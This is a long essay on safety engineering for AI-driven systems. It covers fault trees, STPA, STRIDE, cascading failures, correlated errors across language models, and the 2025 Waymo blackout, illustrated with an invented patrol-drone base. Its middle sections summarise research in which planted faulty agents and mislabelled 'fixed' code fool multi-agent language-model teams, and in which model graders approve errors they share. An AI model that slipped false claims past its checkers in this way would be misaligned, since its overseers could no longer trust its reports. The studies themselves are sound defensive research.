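A fault tree begins with one unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. It joins failures with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where one is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unwanted event is a missing alert. On a given patrol, the camera has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the vision model has a 2 percent chance of missing a person in view, and the radio link has a 0.4 percent chance of losing the alert. Any one of these failures would prevent the alert, so the tree joins them with OR. If they are independent, the chance of no alert is 1 − (0.999 × 0.98 × 0.996), or about 2.5 percent.

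The diverted drone does not appear in this tree, because a drone that goes to investigate has not failed. A fault tree's weakness is that it prompts the analyst to ask what could break, and that question does not lead to the diversion. Leveson and Thomas say that methods based on breaking a system into parts cannot identify such causes. That seems too strong, because an analyst who had thought of the diversion could add a branch for "no drone present".

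Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out what would follow. For the drones, this would produce a thorough account of cracked lenses, worn motors and dead batteries. A diagram published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, shows that FMEA covers failures that endanger nobody and leaves out dangerous situations in which nothing has failed. It would record a broken cabin light on the rental cars but not what happened on the ferries.

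STPA can also miss threats that depend on physical layout. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If the base charges all its drones in one shed, a battery fire could destroy the whole swarm, but the control structure would show the drones as separate components and leave out the shed.

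An attack tree is structured much like a fault tree, but has an attacker's goal at the top. For the base, the goal might be "enter without raising an alert", with branches for avoiding the cameras, fooling the vision model and drawing the drones away. Attack trees handle the diversion better than fault trees do because an attack can succeed without any component failing. But they depend heavily on the analyst's ability to think like an attacker, and they leave out threats that involve no attacker, such as the deer.

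STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, has six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (Zisad, *ThreatGPT*, 2025). Repudiation means denying having done something, and elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the system did not grant. Analysts usually start from a diagram of how data moves through the system and apply the categories to it (*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, 2026). The checklist would work well on the drones' tool server, where analysts would ask whether someone can pose as the agent, change a flight command on its way to the drone, or read the video.

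The blanket by the east fence fits the categories less well. The camera is genuine, nobody has altered the data, and the agent has only its normal powers. An analyst could call the diversion a denial of service, because it keeps a drone from its work, but would probably have to think of the attack before finding the category.

STRIDE is better suited to finding threats to information. Someone who copies the drones' training images may never cause an unsafe command, so an analysis built around commands could easily miss the theft. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* describes similar limitations in applying STPA-Sec to systems built around data flows, and proposes an extension. The base would do well to use STPA-Sec for the swarm as a whole, STRIDE for the software that connects it, and FMEA for the parts that wear out.

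### The dispute over probabilities

STPA has no step for estimating how likely a scenario is, which many risk specialists regard as a serious omission. In probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst describes what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that scenarios cannot support decisions about trade-offs unless they come with estimates, and that estimates alone cannot give a full picture of the risk.

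The fault tree for the missing alert illustrates their point. Suppose the base can afford either a better radio or a better vision model. The vision model accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 percentage points, so halving its misses would help far more than a perfect radio. STPA would find both problems, but an analyst who ranked them by the losses they lead to would rank them equally, because both lead to the same losses.

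Supporters of STPA reply that the numbers are often fictitious. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, such as the wear of a metal part, and that the behavior of software and people does not follow one. Engineers also tend to calculate the risk for a whole system by combining figures for its parts, which works only if they know how the parts affect each other. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

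A defender of probabilistic assessment could fairly answer that the battery estimate was bad and should be replaced with a better one. Touzet and colleagues themselves criticise published work for neglecting how one event changes the probability of another. In the drone example, two drones that each miss 2 percent of intruders would together miss only 0.04 percent if their mistakes were independent. If they run the same vision model on the same snowy night, the figure may be close to 2 percent.

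Deliberate attacks are harder to quantify. Suppose deer and blowing rubbish draw the drone away on 3 percent of patrols. Adding this to the fault tree raises the chance of no alert from about 2.5 to about 5.4 percent. But an intruder who knows about the rule can leave a blanket by the east fence on a chosen night, raising the chance that the drone is away to nearly 100 percent. Engineers could not detect this risk from a thousand earlier patrols, even if all of them had gone perfectly.

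Leveson and Thomas object to assigning conventional software a failure rate because it gives the same wrong answer every time the same conditions arise. A vision model's answers are also repeatable, but its measured error rate helps predict how often it will be wrong on familiar kinds of images. The objection is therefore weaker for a vision model in familiar conditions than for a flight control program, but it applies fully when the weather changes or an attacker chooses what the camera sees.

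Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates of the general risk with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues also treat STPA as one of several ways to build the scenarios that an estimate needs, so the two approaches conflict less than the dispute suggests. For the drones, the base could sensibly estimate the rates of hardware faults and ordinary missed detections, but impose the rule about uncovered fence without first calculating how often attackers use blankets.

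### Which method finds more?

Leveson and Thomas say that in all the many evaluations comparing STPA with traditional methods, including fault trees and FMEA, STPA found every cause that the others found and many more. The extra causes often involved software or situations in which nothing failed. They report that in some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

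These results would be remarkable if independently confirmed, but they come from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The tests with a hidden accident are the most persuasive because their correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the analysis. Otherwise, researchers mostly compare an analysis with one by human experts. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* criticises this reliance on experts and proposes testing threat models on applications with known vulnerabilities.

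The number of hazards a team lists is a poor measure of how complete the list is. In the wargame, Blue listed "falsely detects adversarial activity" and "does not detect adversarial activity" as separate hazards, while Red covered both with one hazard, a drone that cannot accurately collect and report mission data. Blue listed seven hazards to Red's six, but it was Blue that missed one. The count of unsafe control actions is even easier to inflate, because an analyst can triple it by splitting one context into rain, snow and fog.

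### Language models as analysts

STPA is slow and repetitive, so researchers have begun to give parts of it to language models. Its checklist of ways a control action can go wrong seems to suit them, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through it, with engineers reviewing the results. But the measured quality varies widely. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews earlier trials. In one, about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 had to be corrected by an expert. In another, which used four leading models for a related method called a hazard and operability study, only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios made sense.

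*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports much better results. Human raters judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. The test system was an aircraft braking example from the STPA handbook, which the model may well have seen in training. The raters also seem to have been generous, since the scenarios include a malfunctioning autopilot and the structural failure of a wing, which have little to do with braking.

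A high score for what a model wrote also doesn't show that its answer is complete. To measure omissions, researchers need a complete answer to compare with. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) notes that no structured dataset of STPA results exists, so its researchers had to score their own system against reference answers for the task.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a tool designed to prevent omissions. For every controller and command, it creates four blanks, one for each kind of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a language model also draws up the control structure that determines the blanks. If it leaves out the drones' camera supplier, the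 analysis will not cover what happens when that supplier sends a bad update.

Tetteh and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to tell whether two models agreed. Their first comparison reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching items by shared words worked better, but still showed 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than comparing meanings. In another early result, the tool seemed to jump to full coverage of their safety principles, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. To judge a claim that one model found more hazards than another, readers probably need to know how the researchers matched the hazards and whether they repeated the test.

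Results for STRIDE are no more reassuring. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 8 models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories, which is much easier than finding the threats. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling.

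Models may improve quickly, and several of these trials used models that are now old. But Siddique's main concern would remain even with a much better model. An engineer who starts from an AI draft tends to check what is there and spend less time looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70 percent of the effort would go into checking. If the draft covers only the vision model, for example, the engineer may correct every line and never think of the blanket. The engineer may also think of a hazard but discard it because the AI did not mention it.

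The 60 to 70 percent figure is an estimate, and Siddique's argument is a mathematical theory supported by research on automation in other fields. It has not been tested directly on safety engineers. Still, the precaution it suggests takes little effort. The engineers at the base would write their own list of unsafe actions before seeing any AI output, and then ask the model what they had missed.

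## How do failures spread from one system to another?

Failures spread between systems through dependence, common causes and feedback. In dependence, one system fails because another stops supplying something it needs. For example, if the company that hosts the agent's language model has an outage, the drones get no new orders. A common cause affects several systems at once. For example, snow can affect every drone if they all run the same vision model. In feedback, each system's reaction makes things worse for the other, so the problem can keep growing after its original cause has gone.

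The remedies differ. A second language model from another company would help during the outage, for example, but would not stop a feedback loop.

### Dependence in both directions

Dependence is most dangerous when it runs both ways, as when power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple mathematical model of this. It has two networks of equal size, for example one of power stations and one of computers, with random links inside each. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The model starts with a randomly chosen fraction of the stations failing, then tracks how failures spread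 back and forth between the networks.

A single network with an average of k links per node falls apart when the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, p, drops below 1/k. Two fully interdependent networks collapse when p drops below 2.4554/k. (*Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading* (2011) reaches the same constant by a different derivation.) With four links per node, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes before it falls apart, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 percent.

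Suppose 40 percent of the stations fail, just past the threshold for total collapse. Some of the surviving stations lose their connection to the main cluster, which leaves 53 percent of the stations working. The computers paired with the failed stations also fail, which cuts off more computers, so only 43 percent of the pairs still work. The next rounds leave 39, 36 and 34 percent, and the decline continues until nothing works. If the stations had not needed the computers, 53 percent of them would have kept working.

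The mathematics also explains why the collapse is sudden. Let S be the fraction of nodes still working at the end. A node with k random links on average has a chance of 1 − e^(−kS) of being linked to the working cluster. For a single network, this gives

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

In the interdependent pair, a node needs that connection in both networks, so

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

When S is small, the expression in brackets is roughly kS. For the single network, the right-hand side is about pkS, so a small cluster can sustain itself as long as pk is greater than 1. For the pair, it is about pk²S², which is much smaller than S when S is small enough, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The single network therefore shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial damage increases. The pair with four links per node still has 31 percent of its nodes working at the threshold, but loses all of them if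 the damage is any worse.

Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they lose this value when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

### Partial dependence and real infrastructure

Most real networks do not depend on each other completely. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extended the model so that only some nodes need a partner, and found that the networks collapse suddenly when coupling is strong but decline gradually when it is weak. For example, if every computer needs a power station, the decline is gradual as long as fewer than about 21 percent of the stations need a computer. Failures still pass back and forth, but they do not bring everything down at once. Making enough stations able to run without computers therefore makes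 the failure gradual as well as smaller.

This is less reassuring for a city, where most links are between neighbours. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaces the random networks with square grids and finds a sudden collapse at any level of coupling. A single grid breaks into disconnected pieces when fewer than 59 percent of its nodes survive the initial failure. For two fully coupled grids, the threshold is 83 percent.

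Real infrastructure differs from these models in two main ways. First, a failure in a power grid can spread beyond neighbouring components. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Second, connections between networks can also help prevent failures. A communication network lets operators in a control centre see which lines are overloaded and reduce supply or demand before those lines fail.

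In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communication network and simulated the random failure of 5 percent of the nodes. In a version of Buldyrev's model, more coupling always made the grid more fragile. In two of three versions with realistic power flows, more coupling made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could disable communication nodes. Coupling did harm in the third, where each coupled part of the grid shut down as soon as its communication node failed.

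These results also come from simulations, but they suggest that the number of connections matters less than what a system does when a connection fails. Korkali and colleagues recommend backup batteries for critical equipment, including traffic signals on important routes, a precaution relevant to the San Francisco blackout. The simple models are still a useful warning that two networks can be much more fragile together than either is alone, but a city should not use their thresholds in its safety plan.

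The thresholds mean even less for the drones, because the mathematics assumes very large networks. The base can instead list what each part depends on and check for circular dependencies. Suppose the drones relay radio signals for one another. If one lands, the agent loses contact with the drones beyond it. If those drones are programmed to land when they lose contact, they take more relays out of service. The base could stop the failure from spreading by having them continue their last patrol for a few minutes while another drone takes over as relay.

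### Wrong outputs

In the network models, a part either works or fails. An AI component is more likely to keep running and pass on a wrong answer, which the next part may accept. Researchers have studied this mostly in teams of language-model agents, where they can plant an error and measure the damage.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote its instructions to make it produce subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematical problems, translating and judging text. Performance fell by 23.7 percent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 percent in flat teams, where all the agents discuss the work, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, where a senior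 agent oversees the others. Among the tasks, performance fell most on code, by 22.6 percent, and least on translation, by 4.7 percent.

The ranking of the three structures held for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical structure, 12.1 and 9.2 percent. It is also unclear whether hierarchy itself made the difference. Each structure was represented by only two systems, which differed in other ways, and the senior agent in the hierarchical systems could compare several answers to the same problem, which a commander who receives a single report cannot do.

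The drones' chain from vision model to agent to flight control is linear, so the result is a reason to add a check. Huang and colleagues tried telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector to review all messages. In one linear coding team, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two checks together restored it to 75.0. But when faulty code included a comment saying that the bug had been corrected, all six systems accepted the code. Agents might also accept a false report that a drone has already checked the north fence.

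*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and better controlled experiment, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same computing budget. Agents in independent teams worked separately, and nobody compared their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent checked the others' work. Agents in decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both.

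| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column estimate the extra computing work that results from coordination failures, so the figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table give 1.18 for independent teams. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

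The figure of 17.2 could hardly be a ratio of failure rates, because the main experiments used teams of at most four agents. If each of n agents independently makes an error with probability p, and any one error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that this is never more than n times the failure rate of one agent. For example, a team of four agents that each err 2 percent of the time would fail 7.8 percent of the time, which is 3.9 times as often as one agent.

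Results for particular tasks are more useful to a designer. Centralised teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Directing a patrol seems closer to the planning tasks, so splitting the drone agent into several specialists could easily make it perform worse.

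Newer work complicates the case for a central checker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as spreading among agents much like an infection. It takes hold if agents pick it up from one another faster than they correct it. Suppose five agents all talk to one another. In each round, an agent has a 10 percent chance of adopting an error from any one mistaken agent, and a 30 percent chance of correcting an error it already holds. One mistaken agent then creates about 0.4 new errors per round while correcting 0.3, so the error spreads. In the experiments, errors saturated teams quickly when messages passed through a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised teams.

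This may be consistent with the earlier results, since a hub can stop an error by checking what it receives, or spread the error to every agent connected to it by repeating it. Huang and colleagues likewise found that errors did more damage in agents that assigned work than in those that carried it out. If the drone agent is the hub, the base should probably put more effort into checking that agent's orders than into checking any single drone's report.

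It is largely unknown whether these results carry over to physical systems. Kim, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve no robots or real-world feedback. A coding agent can run its program, see it fail and try again with little harm done. A drone that flies the wrong way leaves the fence uncovered while the agents discuss it, and that discussion could be slow, since centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. Physical systems also have protections that a conversation lacks, such as a flight control system that prevents a drone from flying into the ground whatever the agent orders. The base can therefore learn very little about its drones from the percentages. The advice to check an output before acting on it still seems sound, provided the check is quick enough.

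An inspector also has to catch mistakes that the other parts miss. Huang and colleagues planted their errors, and an inspector running the same model as the other parts could presumably recognise many of them. It may be much worse at finding mistakes the model makes on its own.

### Common causes

Adding a second detector at the fence can make a missed intruder much less likely. If each detector misses an intruder with probability 0.01, and their misses are independent, both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The probability is higher if the same fog can blind both detectors, or if the same technician set both up wrongly.

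Engineers often estimate the effect of such shared causes with the beta-factor method. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it as splitting each component's failures into a fraction β with a shared cause and a remainder that is independent. Two channels that each fail with probability q then fail together with probability

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the probability that both detectors fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the result of simple multiplication. Nearly all of this probability comes from the shared failures, which adding detectors of the same kind cannot reduce. A third detector would lower it only to about 0.0010, whereas three independent detectors would all fail one time in a million.

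The method is crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. The US nuclear regulator's (NRC's) risk handbook also covers more detailed methods, including one that separates causes that disable two components from those that disable three or more. All of them need a record of past failures, which a new AI component does not have. Recognising which components could fail together is easier. NRC guidance groups components that are similar in, for example, mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The drones match on all four. For missed detections in snow, their β could be close to 1.

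### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying the second vision model from another company may not prevent both models from making the same mistakes. The best measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models and harder-to-guess questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

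Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A base that chose the two best models might therefore get less diversity than one that chose a good model and a mediocre one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because the vote included weaker models, but adding voters clearly did not make up for those mistakes.

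These percentages measure how often two models make the same error when both are wrong, while β concerns how often they are wrong together, so none of the percentages is a value of β. Both measures matter to the base. If the two vision models fail on the same image but give different answers, the disagreement can at least alert the operator, but if they both report a deer, the operator sees no sign of a problem.

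The same problem affects AI components that check other AI components. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted the errors it shared with them. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. A language model that reviews the drone agent's orders could approve a bad order because it makes the same error as the agent.

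Results on text questions may not apply to images of a fence at night, but attacks that fool one vision model often fool others, which suggests that vision models share weaknesses too. The base could measure the overlap by running both models on the same 10,000 images of people at the fence and counting the misses. If each model misses 100 images and the misses are independent, the two should have about one miss in common. If they have 11 in common, the chance of a joint failure is 0.0011, as in the earlier calculation. The test would have to include snow, fog and crawling people, because an average dominated by clear days could hide a complete overlap in bad weather.

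A different kind of sensor is probably a better second detector than a different model. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends diverse components and several layers of defence, with simple, conventional parts guarding the AI where possible. It notes that this is hard when the guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car. The problem is easier at the base, because a vibration sensor on the fence can detect someone climbing it without having to recognise a person, and is not affected by snow on a camera lens. The sensor could still share a power supply with the drones' chargers, so the search for common causes of failure has to extend beyond the AI.

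### Feedback

A feedback loop, like the one involving the anti-theft devices on the ferries, can cause a loss even when no part has broken. Bloomfield and Rushby call such accidents "system failures", and their examples include the banking collapse of 2008. In a power grid, an overloaded line disconnects to prevent damage, which pushes its power onto other lines that may then overload and disconnect too. Each disconnection makes the next more likely, even though every line is working as its designers intended.

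Something similar could happen between the drone agent and its operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors produce 8 alerts a minute and the operator can deal with 10. Because alerts sometimes get lost, the agent resends those that nobody has acknowledged, adding one duplicate a minute for every two alerts waiting. If B alerts are waiting now, the number waiting a minute later is

B + 8 + 0.5B − 10 = 1.5B − 2.

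The backlog keeps growing once it exceeds 4. A backlog of 3 falls to 2.5 and soon disappears, but a backlog of 6 grows to 7, then 8.5, then nearly 11, even though the sensors still produce only 8 alerts a minute. An intruder could use a few decoys to set off a short burst of alerts, and the agent and the operator would keep the backlog growing after the decoys stopped.

Testing the agent and the operator separately would not reveal this failure, because resending a lost alert is sensible and the operator is fast enough for the normal load. An analyst could find it in the control structure by asking what the agent does when the operator is slow, and how that affects the operator. An operator who could handle 12 alerts a minute would raise the tipping point from 4 to 8, but the intruder would need only a few more decoys. Having the agent mark the original alert as urgent instead of sending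 a duplicate would work better, because the backlog would then fall by 2 alerts a minute, however large it was.

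## What happens when the system falls back on people?

Falling back on people works well when only a few machines need help at a time. But a shared cause, such as a power cut, can leave hundreds needing help within minutes, and there may not be enough people to respond. This happened to San Francisco's robotaxis on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can ask remote workers for advice. The workers do not steer the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US team that manages crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. The remote workers respond when a car sends a question rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can accept or reject their answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

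On 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some signals were already out at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power too. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and the workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections,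 which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or call them back. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm. The regulator's definition covers only stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that it cannot always tell from its records whether the help was necessary, and that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In over 96 percent of cases, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. SFCTA probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

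The filing contains little about the emergency services. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves. City officials gave more information at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a deputy fire chief who said that a car entered an area it should have avoided, where crews were already working, and a firefighter went to deal with it.

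These accounts can all be true. Most of the stops probably did little harm, and a handful did a lot because of where they happened. The 96 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A better measure would be how long cars blocked emergency routes, but at the hearing Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. One of its managers took full responsibility there for what he called "communication gaps". The company told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's new rules should address.

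Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's account mostly supports him. *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and started adjusting them to the size of its fleet only after the blackout.

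Koopman also said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems. On Waymo's timeline, that would have been about an hour earlier. It would have helped, but the cars would still have had to pass dark signals on the way to a depot or a parking space, and would have sent many of the same requests. A better time to suspend the service was between noon and 5 pm, when signals were already out but the workers could still keep up. Waymo would have had to treat the blackout itself as a reason to take cars off the road, before any got stuck.

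### Why a fleet can stop so suddenly

A simple queue shows how this kind of fallback saturates. All the rates are invented. The example assumes a fleet of 829 cars, although Waymo's cars may not all have been on the road at once. It also assumes 70 remote workers, roughly the number Waymo reported on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles. The number available to San Francisco on the night of the blackout may have been quite different.

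Suppose each car drives for 5 minutes, asks for help, and stands still until a worker has dealt with the request. Each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so the 70 workers can deal with 140 a minute. If all 829 cars were moving, they would send about 166 requests a minute, so a queue forms. Stopped cars don't send new requests, however, so the queue stops growing once the moving cars send only 140 a minute. At that point, 700 cars are moving and 129 are standing still, of which 70 are being helped and 59 are waiting.

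More generally, let N be the number of cars, c the number of workers, T the driving time between requests and s the time a worker spends on each. If N is greater than c(1 + T/s), the workers cannot keep up, and the number of cars standing still is about

N − cT/s.

If N is well below that limit, there is hardly any queue, and the only stopped cars are the roughly Ns/(T + s) that workers are helping.

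| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 52 | 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 129 | 55 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 269 | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 479 | 6 minutes 51 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 60 seconds | 129 | 1 minute 51 seconds |

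The top row could be an ordinary day. Only about 7 of the 70 workers are busy at any moment, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the company has far too many. When requests come every 5 minutes, the workers are close to their limit but keep up if each request takes 20 seconds. At 60 seconds, which is plausible if the scenes are confusing, more than half the fleet stands still.

Stopped cars can also make the overload worse by adding to traffic, which causes other cars to get into difficulty more often. If the driving time between requests falls from 5 minutes to 4, the number of stopped cars more than doubles. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others that evening, and a worker who answers a car stuck behind another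 waiting car spends time without getting either one moving.

The example explains how a fleet could go from no notable trouble to blocked intersections without any car's software getting worse. It is not a reconstruction, and the real evening was much milder. In the 60-second case, the workers would deal with about 3,850 requests in 55 minutes, with cars stopped for an average of nearly 7 minutes, whereas Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least 2 minutes in 11 hours.

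Hiring more workers would help, but it is an expensive way to prepare for a rare event. The fleet would need at least 76 workers at 30 seconds per request and 139 at 60 seconds, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests can work just as well, as the last row of the table shows. Waymo mostly chose this approach. It can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they do not need to send a request for each dark signal. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests.

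The drawback is that people check fewer crossings at intersections with no working signals. How much that matters depends on how often a worker's answer prevented a mistake, which outsiders cannot find out. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies the senator questioned about their remote workers refused to disclose how often the workers intervene.

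### Safe for one car, harmful for a city

Autonomous vehicles generally stop and request help when their software cannot reliably determine what to do. This is usually sensible for a single car, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue.

Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry's standard on levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". A level 4 system must be able to reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably level 3.

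His proposal would improve where each car stops but would not address how many stop at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 829 cars gets stuck once a year for 10 minutes, at unrelated times. On average, 0.016 cars would be stuck at any moment, so there would rarely be even one, and a fire engine could usually drive around it. An engineer who studied the cars one by one could fairly conclude that stopping was safe. But in a blackout, the cars get stuck for the same reason at the same time, and the fire engine may have no way around them. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

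Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped and who needs the road. The robotaxi company knows how many cars have stopped and the fire department knows who needs the road, so neither can judge alone whether a stop is safe. The base has a simpler version of the problem. It makes sense for one drone to hover and wait for the operator's decision, but if all the drones do so in the same snowstorm, none are left to patrol the fence.

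### Over-trust, late handover and too many alarms

Even when there are enough people to take over, they can fail as a fallback, for instance because they have come to trust the machine too much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of the agent's proposed orders is bad. An attentive operator who rejects 90 percent of the bad orders lets through 1 bad order per 1,000 proposals. If the same operator later approves most orders after a glance and catches only 20 percent of the bad ones, 8 per 1,000 get through. The log would look much the same in both cases, because the operator approves nearly every order in both.

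Machines can rely too much on people as well. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. One incident does not show how often this happens, but it suggests that the person and the software are not independent checks on each other, because a car that asks for help when it is unsure may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

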